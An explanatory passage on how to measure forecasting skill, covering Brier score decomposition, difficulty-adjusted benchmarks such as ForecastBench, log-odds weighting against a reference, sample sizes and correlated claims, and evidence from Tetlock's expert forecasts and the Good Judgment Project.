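The skill score becomes erratic when the reference is nearly certain and right. Suppose the reference assigns 99% to each of 100 claims, a forecaster assigns 97%, and all of them come true. The reference's Brier score is 0.0001 and the forecaster's is 0.0009. Both are excellent, but the forecaster's skill score is −8. For very safe claims, the difference between the Brier scores is more informative than their ratio.

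### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

Before he wrote the history of the Finley affair, Allan Murphy had found a way to split the Brier score into three parts. The tester groups the claims by stated probability. If group k has n claims with stated probability p, a share f of them came true, and F is the share of all N claims that came true, then

Brier score = sum of n(p − f)² / N − sum of n(f − F)² / N + F(1 − F),

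where each sum runs over the groups. The first part is the calibration error, which is zero when stated probabilities match frequencies. The second is resolution, which measures how well the forecaster separated claims that were likely to come true from claims that weren't. The third is uncertainty, which depends only on the outcomes and is largest when half the claims come true.

| | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
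|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious group | 0.0004 | 0 | 0.1056 | 0.106 |
| Dramatic group | 0.3600 | 0 | 0.2100 | 0.570 |
| Finley, read as 100% or 0% | 0.0186 | 0.0025 | 0.0179 | 0.034 |

Both groups have zero resolution because each gave all its claims the same probability. Most of the dramatic group's error comes from poor calibration, which recalibration removes. The remaining 0.21 is twice the cautious group's score, but only because events that happen 30% of the time are harder to predict than events that happen 88% of the time.

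Finley's resolution is small in absolute terms because tornadoes are rare. Dividing it by the uncertainty gives 0.14, which is his skill score if "favourable" means a 28% chance and "unfavourable" a 0.9% chance. If the tester treats his words as complete certainty instead, his skill score is −0.90. He therefore resembles the dramatic group, because he had real knowledge but shows skill only after the tester corrects his confidence. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle got the same 0.14 from his own formula in 1885, long before the Brier score existed.

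The reference in this calculation is the tornado rate for the same three months, which nobody could have known in advance. The meteorologist Henry Clayton objected to this in 1889 and thought forecasters should have to beat the rate from earlier years.

Calibration on its own can favour the less useful forecaster. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a conclave with 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the others. The second is less well calibrated, because one in five of the favourites won instead of one in ten. But the second forecaster scores better than the first, with a skill relative to the 1% forecasts of 0.14 on the Brier score and 0.43 on the logarithmic score. Cautious forecasters can easily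 achieve perfect calibration by repeating base rates, so it isn't proof of insight.

The three-way split was designed for repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, warn that it doesn't carry over easily to sets of questions about many topics. Suppose half the questions are coin tosses and half concern events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who knows only which kind each question is, and states those chances, gets a resolution of 0.051 when the uncertainty is 0.199. The forecaster therefore reaches about a quarter of the maximum possible resolution just by telling the two kinds of question apart.

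Pooling can also hide the pattern the tester is looking for. The cautious and dramatic groups together made 200 claims at 90% confidence, of which 59% came true. A tester who saw only the pooled figure might conclude that both groups were moderately overconfident, when one was almost perfectly calibrated and the other was wildly overconfident.

### Scores on different questions

Doolittle complained in 1888 that nothing valuable comes from averaging success rates for different kinds of prediction. The Brier score has the same weakness. Paleka and colleagues consider 50 coin-toss questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance. Stating those chances gives an average Brier score of 0.149. A forecaster who also foresees every rare event improves this to 0.125. Another forecaster knows nothing extra about the rare events but improves the Brier score on the coin tosses from 0.25 to 0.15,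 which gives an average of about 0.10. The second forecaster looks much better, and the first can't catch up by learning more about rare events because those predictions are already perfect.

The logarithmic score nearly removes that gap. If the second forecaster earned the 0.15 by saying 82% or 18% and being right 82% of the time, the averages are 0.347 for the first forecaster and 0.338 for the second. A skill score over the whole set is still much higher for the second forecaster, at 0.34 against 0.16, so the tester has to calculate skill separately for each kind of question. The first forecaster has a skill of 1 on rare events and 0 on coin tosses, while the second has 0 and 0.4.

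A forecast's score can depend more on the question than on the forecaster. In *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, Jenkins and Cardei (2026) gave seven language models the same 40 questions from the prediction website Manifold, with the same briefings. The question accounted for 85.2% of the variation in Brier scores, and the model for 0.5%. In two other sets of 40 questions, the figures were 77% and 61% for the question, and 3.2% and 7.5% for the model.

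Seven models are too few to estimate the model's share precisely, as Jenkins and Cardei acknowledge, and language models trained on similar text probably differ less than human pundits do. The figures also describe single forecasts. When everyone answers the same large set of questions, the questions' difficulty affects everyone equally. But published predictions almost never cover the same questions, so a raw score mostly reflects what the forecaster chose to predict.

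The best remedy is to compare forecasters only on questions that both answered. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Kevin Murphy (2026) attributes 62% of the variation in his data to question difficulty. His forecasting system answered two batches of questions and scored 73.3, on a scale where higher is better. A rival based on the model Grok answered only one of the batches and scored 70.5. On the batch they shared, the gap fell from 2.8 points to 1.4, a difference that chance could easily have produced.

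Even a paired comparison needs many questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters head to head with the ten best AI forecasting bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, but results varied so much between questions that a gap at least that large would appear 93.5% of the time if the two teams were equally good.

When forecasters answered only some of the same questions, a tester can compare each forecaster's score on a question with the scores of others who answered it. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* takes each forecaster's Brier score, subtracts the average score on that question, and divides by the standard deviation. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) instead subtracts the score of the crowd's median forecast when the forecaster answered, which also accounts for forecasting getting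 easier as the resolution date approaches.

The choice between these two corrections matters because forecasters can copy the crowd. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) proves that copying the crowd's average forecast never scores worse than the average of the individual scores. Suppose two people forecast 20% and 80%. Their scores average 0.34 whatever happens, but someone who copies the midpoint gets a better score of 0.25 and appears skilled. Measuring the copier against the crowd's average forecast correctly gives a score of zero.

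Sempere and Lawsen also show that average scores reward forecasters for choosing safe questions. A forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.09 should expect to worsen it by answering any question with a true chance between 10% and 90%, even if they know that chance exactly. A forecast between 30% and 70% would worsen the average whatever happened. Subtracting the crowd's score changes the incentive but doesn't remove it. If the crowd puts an event at 5%, someone who knows it won't happen can gain only 0.0025, so a good forecaster who wants a large average lead does better to skip the question. Cautious claims leave little room to show knowledge, so a tester should expect measured skill on them to be small.

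### ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment

ForecastBench is a continuing test of language models run by the Forecasting Research Institute, and it has to compare forecasters who share no questions at all. Its models arrive at different times and answer questions about different months. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describe a difficulty-adjusted Brier score, which works roughly like this:

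adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question.

For questions taken from prediction markets, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price, so the adjustment amounts to scoring against a reference forecast. If the reference forecast in the two-group example were the market price, the cautious group would score 0, the dramatic group +0.32, and the recalibrated dramatic group −0.04. Lower is better, so the groups rank in the same order as under the skill score.

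Other questions come from data series and have no market price, so the Institute estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each forecaster together. Suppose forecaster A beats B by 0.10 on one question, and C beats B by 0.05 on another. A then appears to be 0.05 better than C, although they never answered the same question. This inference holds only if B forecast equally well both times, and each extra comparison in a chain adds error.

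Today's AI models have been compared only indirectly with the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute last collected forecasts from superforecasters, people identified as exceptionally accurate in earlier tournaments, in 2024. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them, but cautioned that the extrapolation grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the comparison set improving AI systems against a fixed record of human performance. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' services, but the Institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

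The market adjustment also has problems. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) recalculated 423,396 forecasts and found that the benchmark measures difficulty using the market price on the day forecasts are due, but shows forecasters a price from ten days earlier. The newer price has a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843, so someone who copied the price they saw would appear slightly worse than the market.

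The adjustment also assumes that the gap between a forecaster's error and the market's is the same on easy and hard questions. Dominus found that when the market's error rises by 0.10, the average forecaster's error rises by only about 0.067. Subtracting the market's full error therefore makes forecasters who got harder questions look better than they are. This had a negligible effect on the superforecasters' score, but it might matter for another set of questions. A tester can guard against it by comparing forecasters within bands of reference probability, such as all claims between 5% and 15%.

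Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none demonstrably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Some models seem to have stuck to the price because they could hardly improve on it. Bastani and colleagues found that forecasts from GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. It had the best score of any model on market questions at the time because, like the cautious group, it repeated what was already known.

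In March 2026 ForecastBench changed the number it publishes. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, replaced the Brier score with the Brier Index:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%.

A forecaster who always says 50% scores 50% on this index, and a perfect forecaster scores 100%. The cautious group would score 67%, the dramatic group 25%, and the recalibrated dramatic group 54%. These scores are easier to read, but they are not the percentage of forecasts that were correct. An index built from raw Brier scores also still ranks the cautious group first.

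The index kept the leaderboard in the same order because it only rescales each average. But taking the square root means that an honest forecast no longer always gets the best expected score, as two readers pointed out and Kučinskas and colleagues acknowledged in a correction on 5 March. For a single question, the index depends only on the plain gap between forecast and outcome, so a forecaster facing a 70% chance does best by claiming 100%. With ten independent questions, the incentive to exaggerate is already very small, and ForecastBench uses hundreds. A tester should therefore avoid the index for a pundit with only three or four predictions, and should never average indexes calculated for each claim.

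Rescaling also affects trends. Kučinskas and colleagues had fitted a straight line to the Brier scores and projected that AI would match the superforecasters in March 2027. A straight line through the index, using the same forecasts, gave May 2027. Comparisons between dates are also unreliable because the benchmark adds the average difficulty of all its questions back to each adjusted score before calculating the index. Between April and August 2026 that average rose by 37%, and the superforecasters' published index for market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts and their lead over the market price was 0.0173 on both dates.

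## Telling skill, easy claims and overconfidence apart

Suppose a tester finds that 82% of cautious forecasters' claims came true, compared with 18% of bold forecasters' claims. This gap has four possible explanations, and more than one may be right. The cautious forecasters may know more, they may have made easier claims, the bold forecasters may have overstated what they knew, or people may have remembered an unrepresentative set of claims.

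| Explanation | Check | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Easy claims | Compare claims with the same reference forecast | The gap disappears |
| Overconfidence | Recalibrate the bold forecasters | Much of their score recovers |
| Selective memory | Compare remembered claims with a complete sample | The gap differs between the two |
| Greater skill | Compare forecasts of the same questions | The cautious forecasters score better |

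### Checking each explanation

In this invented example, easy claims account for the whole gap.

| | Reference forecast 90% | Reference forecast 10% | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious forecasters | 81 of 90 true | 1 of 10 true | 82 of 100 true |
| Bold forecasters | 9 of 10 true | 9 of 90 true | 18 of 100 true |

The two groups did equally well within each column. The cautious forecasters came out ahead overall only because they made 90 claims that were already likely. Here "cautious" and "bold" describe people by the claims they usually make, because two claims with the same reference forecast are equally bold by definition.

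*Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (Pitcan, 2026) lists the errors in an earlier study of Italian football by the same author. One was comparing the study's 53% accuracy with the 33% expected from guessing among a home win, a draw and an away win. The home side wins 44% of matches, so always picking the home team would have produced much of the apparent skill.

Claims matched this way can still differ in other respects. *TimeSeek* (2026), which groups questions by market price, cautions that the groups don't cleanly separate hard questions from easy ones. Whether a die shows a six is pure luck, but a merger with the same one-in-six chance may depend on a decision that some people already know about. If bold forecasters prefer one kind of question and cautious forecasters the other, a gap between matched claims may reflect the topics they chose.

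The tester recalibrates to test for overconfidence. In the scoring example, the dramatic group assigned 90% to claims that the reference put at 10%, and 30% of them came true. The group beat the reference once recalibrated. If only ten of its 100 claims had come true, recalibration would have cut its Brier score from 0.730 to 0.090, the same as the reference's. The group's forecasts would then have been overconfident and added no information beyond the reference.

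To check for selective memory, the tester needs a complete sample of claims and can then look up which ones later articles mention. Suppose the articles mention 12 of the 30 claims that came true and 14 of the 70 that didn't. Hits would then be mentioned at twice the rate of misses, and the hit rate among the mentioned claims would be 46% instead of 30%. The tester could also use that two-to-one ratio to correct other samples of the same kind.

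To compare skill, the tester needs every forecaster to give a probability for the same events. A cautious forecaster might give a coup a 5% chance and a bold one 60%. Ideally, the tester scores the forecasts twice, once as stated and once after recalibrating both groups on earlier questions. If the cautious forecasters score better only on the stated probabilities, the bold ones were overconfident but knew about as much as the cautious ones.

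### A weight for what the forecaster added

One regression can measure both overconfidence and knowledge. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), which is 0 for a probability of 50%, about 2.2 for 90% and about −2.2 for 10%. The model is

log-odds of the true probability = R + w × (S − R),

where R is the log-odds of the reference forecast and S is the log-odds of the stated probability. The weight w measures how far the truth lay along the way from the reference to what the forecaster said. For the dramatic group,

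w = (−0.85 + 2.20) / (2.20 + 2.20) = 0.31,

because the log-odds of 30% is −0.85. The table shows what w would have been with other outcomes.

| Claims that came true, out of 100 | w | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1 | The stated probability was right |
| 50 | 0.50 | The forecasters knew something but overstated it |
| 30 | 0.31 | They knew less and overstated it more |
| 10 | 0 | They added nothing to the reference |
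| 3 | −0.29 | Their claims did worse than the reference implied |

A weight w above 1 means the forecaster was too timid. If the reference says 10%, the forecaster says 20% and such claims come true 30% of the time, w is about 1.7. Someone who shades forecasts to protect a reputation would be likely to show this pattern.

Stated and reference probabilities vary across real claims, so the tester uses software to find the w with the best average logarithmic score. A stated 100% has infinite log-odds, so the tester also has to choose a cap, such as 99%, before starting.

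We can then use the weight to discount new claims. If the dramatic group gives 95% to a claim with a reference probability of 5%, the formula gives −2.94 + 0.31 × 5.89, or about −1.14 in log-odds, which is a probability of about 24%. If the reference probability were 40%, the formula would give about 65%. Recalibrating by stated confidence alone would give both claims the same probability.

The discount is only as reliable as the estimate of w. Even if the 100 claims were independent, the 95% range for w would be 0.21 to 0.40, so the discounted probability for the claim stated at 95% with a reference of 5% could be anywhere from 15% to 36%.

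A simpler method would take a weighted average of the probabilities themselves. The dramatic group's claims came true at a rate a quarter of the way from 10% to 90%, so the weight would be 0.25 and the new claim would get 27.5%. The two methods differ more at the extremes. If the group were 99.9% sure of something with a reference probability of 0.1%, averaging probabilities would give it a 25% chance, and the log-odds formula would give it about 6.5%. The lower figure seems more sensible for a claim with such a low reference probability.

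### Weights from real forecasts

Pitcan used the same log-odds method to test whether statistical models contain information about football that the betting market's final prices before each match, with the bookmaker's margin removed, don't. A model based on goals got a weight of 0.000. To check that the software hadn't just stopped at the lower limit, Pitcan calculated the error for every weight from 0 to 1. The error rose throughout that range, both in the seasons used to choose the weight and in seven later ones.

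A second model, based on shots on target, got a weight of 0.35 when combined with the goals model, so it contained information that the goals model lacked. But when the market price was included, both models got a weight of zero. A forecaster's weight therefore depends on the reference it is combined with, and the same forecaster could add a lot to a simple trend but nothing to a market price.

Economists say that one forecast encompasses another if the second adds nothing to the first. *Forecast Encompassing Tests and Probability Forecasts* (Clements and Harvey, 2006) examines tests of this for probability forecasts.

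A forecaster can score worse than the reference and still improve on it when the two are averaged. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI forecasting system that had a Brier score of 0.126 on a set of heavily traded questions, compared with 0.111 for the market price. The best weighted average of their probabilities (not log-odds) gave the AI system a weight of 0.33, with a 95% range of 0.12 to 0.47, and scored 0.106, better than either alone.

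Forecasters who only repeat the reference provide no evidence about w, because S and R are then equal and every value of w fits equally well. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, compares a departure from the baseline to a bet that wins only if the departures correlate with the outcomes. Someone who repeats the baseline bets nothing, but can still rank highly. In a university contest on the 2010 World Cup, the runner-up copied the bookmakers' odds throughout and finished 0.002 behind MacKay, who admits to having probably been lucky.

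Skill is hard to measure when forecasts differ only slightly from the reference. If a cautious group gives 92% where the reference gives 90%, a tester would need roughly 75,000 claims to estimate w as precisely as 100 claims allow for the dramatic group. So a tester will often know how much to discount a bold forecaster but not whether a cautious one has any skill.

The model also assumes that the reference is well calibrated. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) reports that prices in sports prediction markets are fairly reliable in the last week, but not when the event is more than a month away. Correcting those earlier prices means multiplying their log-odds by 1.74. If no other correction is needed, a price of 10 cents then means a chance of about 2%. Bold claims against such a price would fail more often than the price implied, and w could be negative even if the forecasters were merely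 ignorant.

Pitcan saw a mild version of this. When the model's weight could go below zero, the best value on the earlier seasons was −0.225. The market's probabilities for home wins were slightly underconfident, and moving them away from the even more underconfident model sharpened them. The gain on later seasons was too small to distinguish from chance.

The remedy is to recalibrate the reference first by shifting and stretching its log-odds. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) gives the formula. (The "boldness" in its title means how widely a forecaster's probabilities are spread out, which is a different thing from how unlikely the claims were.)

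### How many claims a test needs

Suppose one group's true hit rate is 70% and the other's is 80%. Testers usually accept a 5% risk of finding a gap that doesn't exist and want an 80% chance of finding one that does. The number of claims needed in each group is then

n = 7.85 × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.70)²,

or about 290, where 7.85 follows from the two chosen risks. With 50 claims per group, which would be a large collection for most pundits, the test would miss the gap almost four times in five. Telling 10% from 15%, a more likely comparison for bold claims, takes about 680 claims per group.

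Scoring probabilities uses more information than counting hits and misses, but the scores are still noisy. MacKay gives an example in which every question has a true chance of 50% and one forecaster is always ten points off. That forecaster has a 16% chance of beating a perfect one over 100 questions and a 2% chance over 400. *Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup* (2020) simulated longer versions of a contest on the tournament's 64 matches. Even if the winner's probabilities had been exactly right, the contest would have needed about 576 matches to give that person a 95% chance of finishing first.

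Differences in skill are usually easier to detect when everyone answers the same questions. *ForecastBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the AI forecasting benchmark of that name, explains that if one model beats another by the same tiny amount on every question, a paired comparison will detect it, however much the scores vary from question to question.

Cautious and bold forecasters disagree more than two similar AI models do, so the differences between their scores on each question vary more. By MacKay's calculation, two forecasters whose probabilities typically differ by 0.1 need a gap of about 0.02 in average Brier score over 100 questions to make chance an unlikely explanation. If their probabilities typically differ by 0.5, the same formula gives a required gap of up to 0.10.

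*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) shows the effect of this variation. The study tested whether AI models forecast 202 questions better after discussing them with each other. Discussion improved the logarithmic score by 0.020 when the models had the same information and by 0.022 when they had different information. Only the first result was statistically significant, because individual results varied twice as much in the second case.

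### When one event decides many claims

These figures assume that the claims succeed or fail independently. If claims come in groups of m, and the outcomes of any two in a group have a correlation of ρ, the tester needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many claims. For groups of ten with a correlation of 0.3, the tester needs 3.7 times as many, or about 1,075 instead of 290. A tester who stopped at 290 would have the equivalent of 78 independent claims and would find the gap only about three times in ten.

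*What a Shorter Contest Really Costs* (2026) applies this correction, which comes from survey sampling, to games in professional esports. It also shows how to estimate ρ from the results. If claims are independent and 70% come true, the number of hits in a group of ten has a variance of 2.1. If the actual variance is 7.8, the ratio is 3.7 and ρ is 0.3.

The penalty grows with the size of the group. With a correlation of 0.3, a hundred claims that depend on one event count as about 3.3 independent claims, and ten thousand count as hardly any more. Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues (2023) point out in *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* that perfectly correlated claims together count as only one.

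They also give an example in which the best forecaster always loses. Every event in a set has the same chance of happening, which is equally likely to be 25% or 75%, and nobody can know which. An honest forecaster says 50% each time and has a Brier score of 0.25. One rival always says 25% and another always says 75%. Whichever is right will average about 0.19 and win, and the other will average about 0.44. Adding more events won't help, because a single hidden coin toss sets the chance for all of them.

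A large surprise can also decide many claims together. Suppose that in January 2020 a cautious group made 300 claims that airline traffic, cinema takings, office rents and so on would stay near their trends that year. The pandemic would have refuted nearly all of them. Counting each failure separately would make the group look incompetent, though it had failed to foresee only one event. Paleka and colleagues expect an event like this to affect almost every question about the real world, and a surprise about the speed of AI progress could settle many technology forecasts at once.

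The opposite error, overrating the cautious forecasters, is probably more common. If a surprise like that comes about one year in ten, a five-year sample has a 59% chance of containing none. The cautious forecasters will then have hundreds of correct claims and no failures.

The tester should group claims that the same events could decide, and report the number of groups. For local elections in the United States, Frongillo and colleagues suggest grouping by state, because a ballot measure in New York affects turnout in neighbouring districts but not in Los Angeles. The tester can estimate the margin of error by redrawing whole groups at random thousands of times and measuring how much the result changes. Murphy does this in some comparisons by keeping all the deadlines of a question together.

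It also helps to test forecasts over several separate periods. Paleka and colleagues add that the forecasts must be made on different dates too, because forecasts from 2023 about 2025 and 2026 would all depend on the 2024 election.

### Writing the plan first

A tester makes many choices, and each one could bias the result. Researchers guard against this by pre-registration, or publishing the plan before looking at the outcomes, which is possible even when the outcomes are already public. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* used written explanations from a forecasting tournament that ended in 2015. The researchers registered their rules for which explanations to keep, which reduced the set from 424,764 to 55,463. They also predicted whether each of sixty patterns of reasoning would go with better or worse forecasts, and they compare the finished paper with the plan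 in an appendix.

A plan for comparing cautious and bold forecasters should specify the source, the main reference forecast, the cap on stated certainty and the rule for grouping related claims. It should also address three less obvious problems.

A claim might count as bold if its reference forecast is below 5%, 10% or 20%. The tester should name one main threshold and report the results for all of them. Someone who runs five independent tests and reports only the best has a 23% chance of finding a "significant" gap where none exists. The chance is smaller when the thresholds overlap, but still above 5%. The regression avoids this problem because it needs no threshold. The tester can also estimate w separately for several bands to see whether forecasters do worse on the boldest claims.

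**Unequal time horizons.** A change with a 5% chance of happening each year has about a 40% chance of happening within ten years, so predicting it is much bolder over one year than over ten. The reference forecast must cover the same period as the claim, and the tester should compare claims that have the same time horizon. The discount may also vary with the horizon, as it did for the sports markets.

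The plan should leave out every claim whose deadline hasn't passed, even if events have already settled it. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. It had been settled by 2025, and the answer had to be "no" because "yes" could not have been confirmed before 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set had been settled early in this way, and at least 10% in another were trivial to answer for the same reason.

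### What old forecasts can't provide

Most historical forecasts were not made with any of these tests in mind. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for evidence on how accurate forecasts are ten or more years ahead, and commissioned a new study. His main finding was that we can learn very little from past forecasts.

In the old records, forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so the tester can't measure overconfidence or estimate w without guessing what their words meant. The records also usually lack a baseline, so the tester can't tell whether the claims were easy. Muehlhauser notes that anyone can build up a long list of correct forecasts by making claims like "the world's population will be above 5 billion in ten years." Forecasters also rarely answered the same questions, which rules out a direct comparison of their skill.

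Even precise claims can be hard to check. According to a 1967 forecast, the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. Muehlhauser's commissioned study found two sources to check this against, but they disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. Vague claims are even harder to check. According to a 1983 forecast, large corporate farms with absentee owners would not account for "a significant number" of farms. This sounds cautious, but it could mean almost anything.

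Many forecasting exercises had no plan to check the results, so the forecasters may not have tried very hard. Almost no study was designed to show why some forecasters do better than others. Cautious forecasters who score better than bold ones on the same questions may also be more experienced, or may have spent longer on each question. To find out whether caution itself helps, researchers would have to assign forecasters to groups at random and make one group more cautious, for example by training it to start from base rates.

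Muehlhauser thinks Tetlock's studies come closest to avoiding these problems. Many of their questions looked 10 or 25 years ahead, but when Tetlock published the results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due. For other old forecasts, a tester may be able to do little more than compare hit rates with a reconstructed reference.

### Results that would count against the observation

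The plan should also specify which results would refute the idea that cautious predictions hold up better. Finding that bold claims come true less often wouldn't support the idea much, because the reference forecast already implied that result.

The claim that bold forecasters are overconfident would fail if their w were close to 1. If people who predicted calm overstated their knowledge just as much, overconfidence would not be linked to boldness. If the gap appeared only among remembered predictions and not in complete samples, it would reflect which predictions people remember.

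The claim that cautious forecasters know more would fail if bold forecasters, once recalibrated, did as well or better on the same questions. It would already be doubtful before recalibration if the gap between cautious and bold forecasters vanished among claims with the same reference forecast. A clearly positive w for the bold forecasters would show that ignoring their predictions loses information, but it would not refute the claim, because the cautious forecasters might still know more.

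Failing to find a gap isn't evidence against one unless the sample was large enough to detect it. With 100 independent claims in each group, hit rates of 78% for cautious forecasters and 75% for bold ones give a gap of 3 points, with a 95% range from −9 to 15. That result is compatible with a large advantage for the cautious forecasters, a moderate one for the bold, or no difference.

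## What the records of political, economic and market forecasts show

Researchers have run parts of these tests on large collections of real forecasts. Some results favour cautious forecasters and others do not, partly because "cautious" can mean either predicting little change or leaving room for doubt.

### Tetlock's foxes and hedgehogs

The best-known evidence for cautious forecasting is Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which draws on about 27,000 forecasts that 284 experts made over roughly twenty years. According to Collins, the experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years' experience in their field. For each question, they assigned probabilities to three possible outcomes.

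Tetlock compared the experts with several simple rules, including a "chimp" that gives all three outcomes the same probability. He also divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who combine many small ideas and change their minds more readily. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, lists the scores. Higher is better, and the average expert scores zero.

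| Forecaster or rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Statistical models using past values of several variables | 0.07 |
| Cautious extension of each case's own trend | 0.035 |
| Aggressive extension of each case's own trend | 0.025 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| All experts | 0 |
| Base rates for the whole period, including the future | 0 |
| Chimp | −0.01 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Base rates from the recent past, narrow comparison group | −0.025 |
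| Base rates from the recent past, broad comparison group | −0.045 |

In the book, simple rules that extended each case's own trend beat the experts, but rules that repeated recent base rates did worse than the chimp. The only base-rate rule that matched the experts used information from the future. The common summary that simple rules beat experts is therefore true only of the trend rules.

Foxes beat hedgehogs on calibration and on discrimination, which is close to what the scoring section called resolution. Merely hedging tends to lower resolution, so foxes weren't just more timid. Since both groups answered the same kind of questions, the result supports the strongest version of the observation, that less dogmatic forecasters know more or use what they know better. Hedgehogs even did worse in their own fields than outside them, and those with extreme political views did worst.

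The book's other famous finding is that better-known experts forecast worse, but the correlation was mild. According to *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, no feature of the experts' backgrounds had a statistically significant effect.

Hedgehogs also knew more than their individual scores suggest. Collins reports that the average of all hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the foxes' average. The foxes' average beat about 70% of individual foxes, but the hedgehogs' average beat 95% of individual hedgehogs. This would happen if hedgehogs had real knowledge but exaggerated it in different directions, so that averaging cancelled the exaggerations.

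Some hedgehogs defended their errors as "the right mistake", arguing that it is better to be safe than sorry. That suggests many of them had predicted trouble that never came. Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for this, but the gap remained.

Open-mindedness hurt the experts' accuracy when they had to think through dramatic scenarios. Tetlock asked some of them about the possible break-up of Canada, first as a simple question and then as many separate paths involving elections, referendums and economic downturns. For the simple question, their probabilities added up to 100%, as they should. For the detailed version, they added up to 158% on average, and to 209% among foxes. When the foxes scaled their answers back to 100%, their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level. Vivid stories inflated their estimates, as expected from Kahneman and Tversky's work.

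The study can't show that caution made the foxes more accurate, because Tetlock didn't assign thinking styles. The scores also combine predictions of change with predictions of stability, so they don't show which kind the foxes were better at. The experts had little at stake and may have answered many questions without much thought.

Random guessing, the "chimp" in Tetlock's comparison, was also harder to beat than it seems. Bryan Caplan objects that Tetlock asked hard questions and offered only sensible answers. Absurd predictions, such as economic growth of a million per cent, were not among the choices, so even random guesses were reasonable.

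### Small revisions and modest claims

Tetlock later helped run the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence agencies' research arm sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Volunteers gave probabilities for political events around the world and could revise them until each question closed. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) analysed over 400,000 of these forecasts on almost 500 questions.

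Atanasov and colleagues measured how often people revised their forecasts, how large the revisions were, and how often people re-entered the same number. If someone says 25%, re-enters it, moves to 45% and then drops to 9%, the two revisions are 20 and 36 points, an average of 28. They compared each person's Brier scores with other people's scores on the same question, so choosing easy questions gave little advantage.

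The most accurate forecasters revised often and in small steps. The least skilled tended to confirm their first forecast or make rare, large changes. This does not show that modest predictions are more accurate, because a forecaster can also revise a confident prediction in small steps.

Suppose the reference forecast gives a coup a 3% chance. One forecaster says 60%, then 62%, then 61%, and another says 3%, then 45%, then 5%. The first revises by an average of 1.5 points and the second by 41, but the first makes a much bolder claim. If no coup happens, and each forecast stands for the same length of time, the first forecaster's Brier score is 0.37 and the second's is 0.07.

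Forecasters who start out confident may even make smaller revisions, because they have less far to move if their confidence is justified. If a forecaster's probability always reflects the evidence so far, the squared revisions, including the final jump to 0% or 100%, should add up on average to p(1 − p), where p is the first forecast. That is 0.25 for a first forecast of 50% but only 0.09 for one of 10%.

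The researchers found that people who made small revisions owed their advantage to better first forecasts, whereas people who revised often improved over time. Small revisions were therefore mostly a sign of a good first forecast.

The tournament also included a randomized experiment, which old records lack. The researchers randomly chose about half of the participants for an hour of training in prediction. Scientific American reports that the trained group then revised more often and in smaller steps, and was more accurate than the untrained group. Because the groups were chosen at random, the training caused the improvement. Atanasov and colleagues found that smaller revisions accounted for part of this effect, but the training may also have taught people to make better first forecasts, so the experiment can't show what would happen if people only made their revisions smaller.

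### What "conservative" means in the Golden Rule

*Golden rule of forecasting* (Armstrong, Green and Graefe, 2015) makes a broader case for caution. (This is J. Scott Armstrong, not the Armstrong who graded Kurzweil.) Their rule is "be conservative", which they turned into a checklist of 28 guidelines. They found 105 papers that compared a method following a guideline with a less conservative one, and 102 of them supported the guidelines. Following a guideline reduced error by 31% on average.

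These numbers don't settle the question, because they depend on a particular definition of "conservative". The everyday meaning, that forecasters should predict less change when they are uncertain, led to contradictions. For example, if a poor country has just removed many of its barriers to trade and investment, lowering its growth forecast would ignore what economists know. In these results, a conservative forecast therefore means one that is consistent with cumulative knowledge about the present and the past.

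Under this definition, a forecast of no change is not always conservative. Suppose a company with a small share of the baked-bean market cuts its price by 20%. A forecast of unchanged sales is cautious in the everyday sense, but Armstrong and colleagues would not call it conservative, because sales of similar products usually rise after a price cut.

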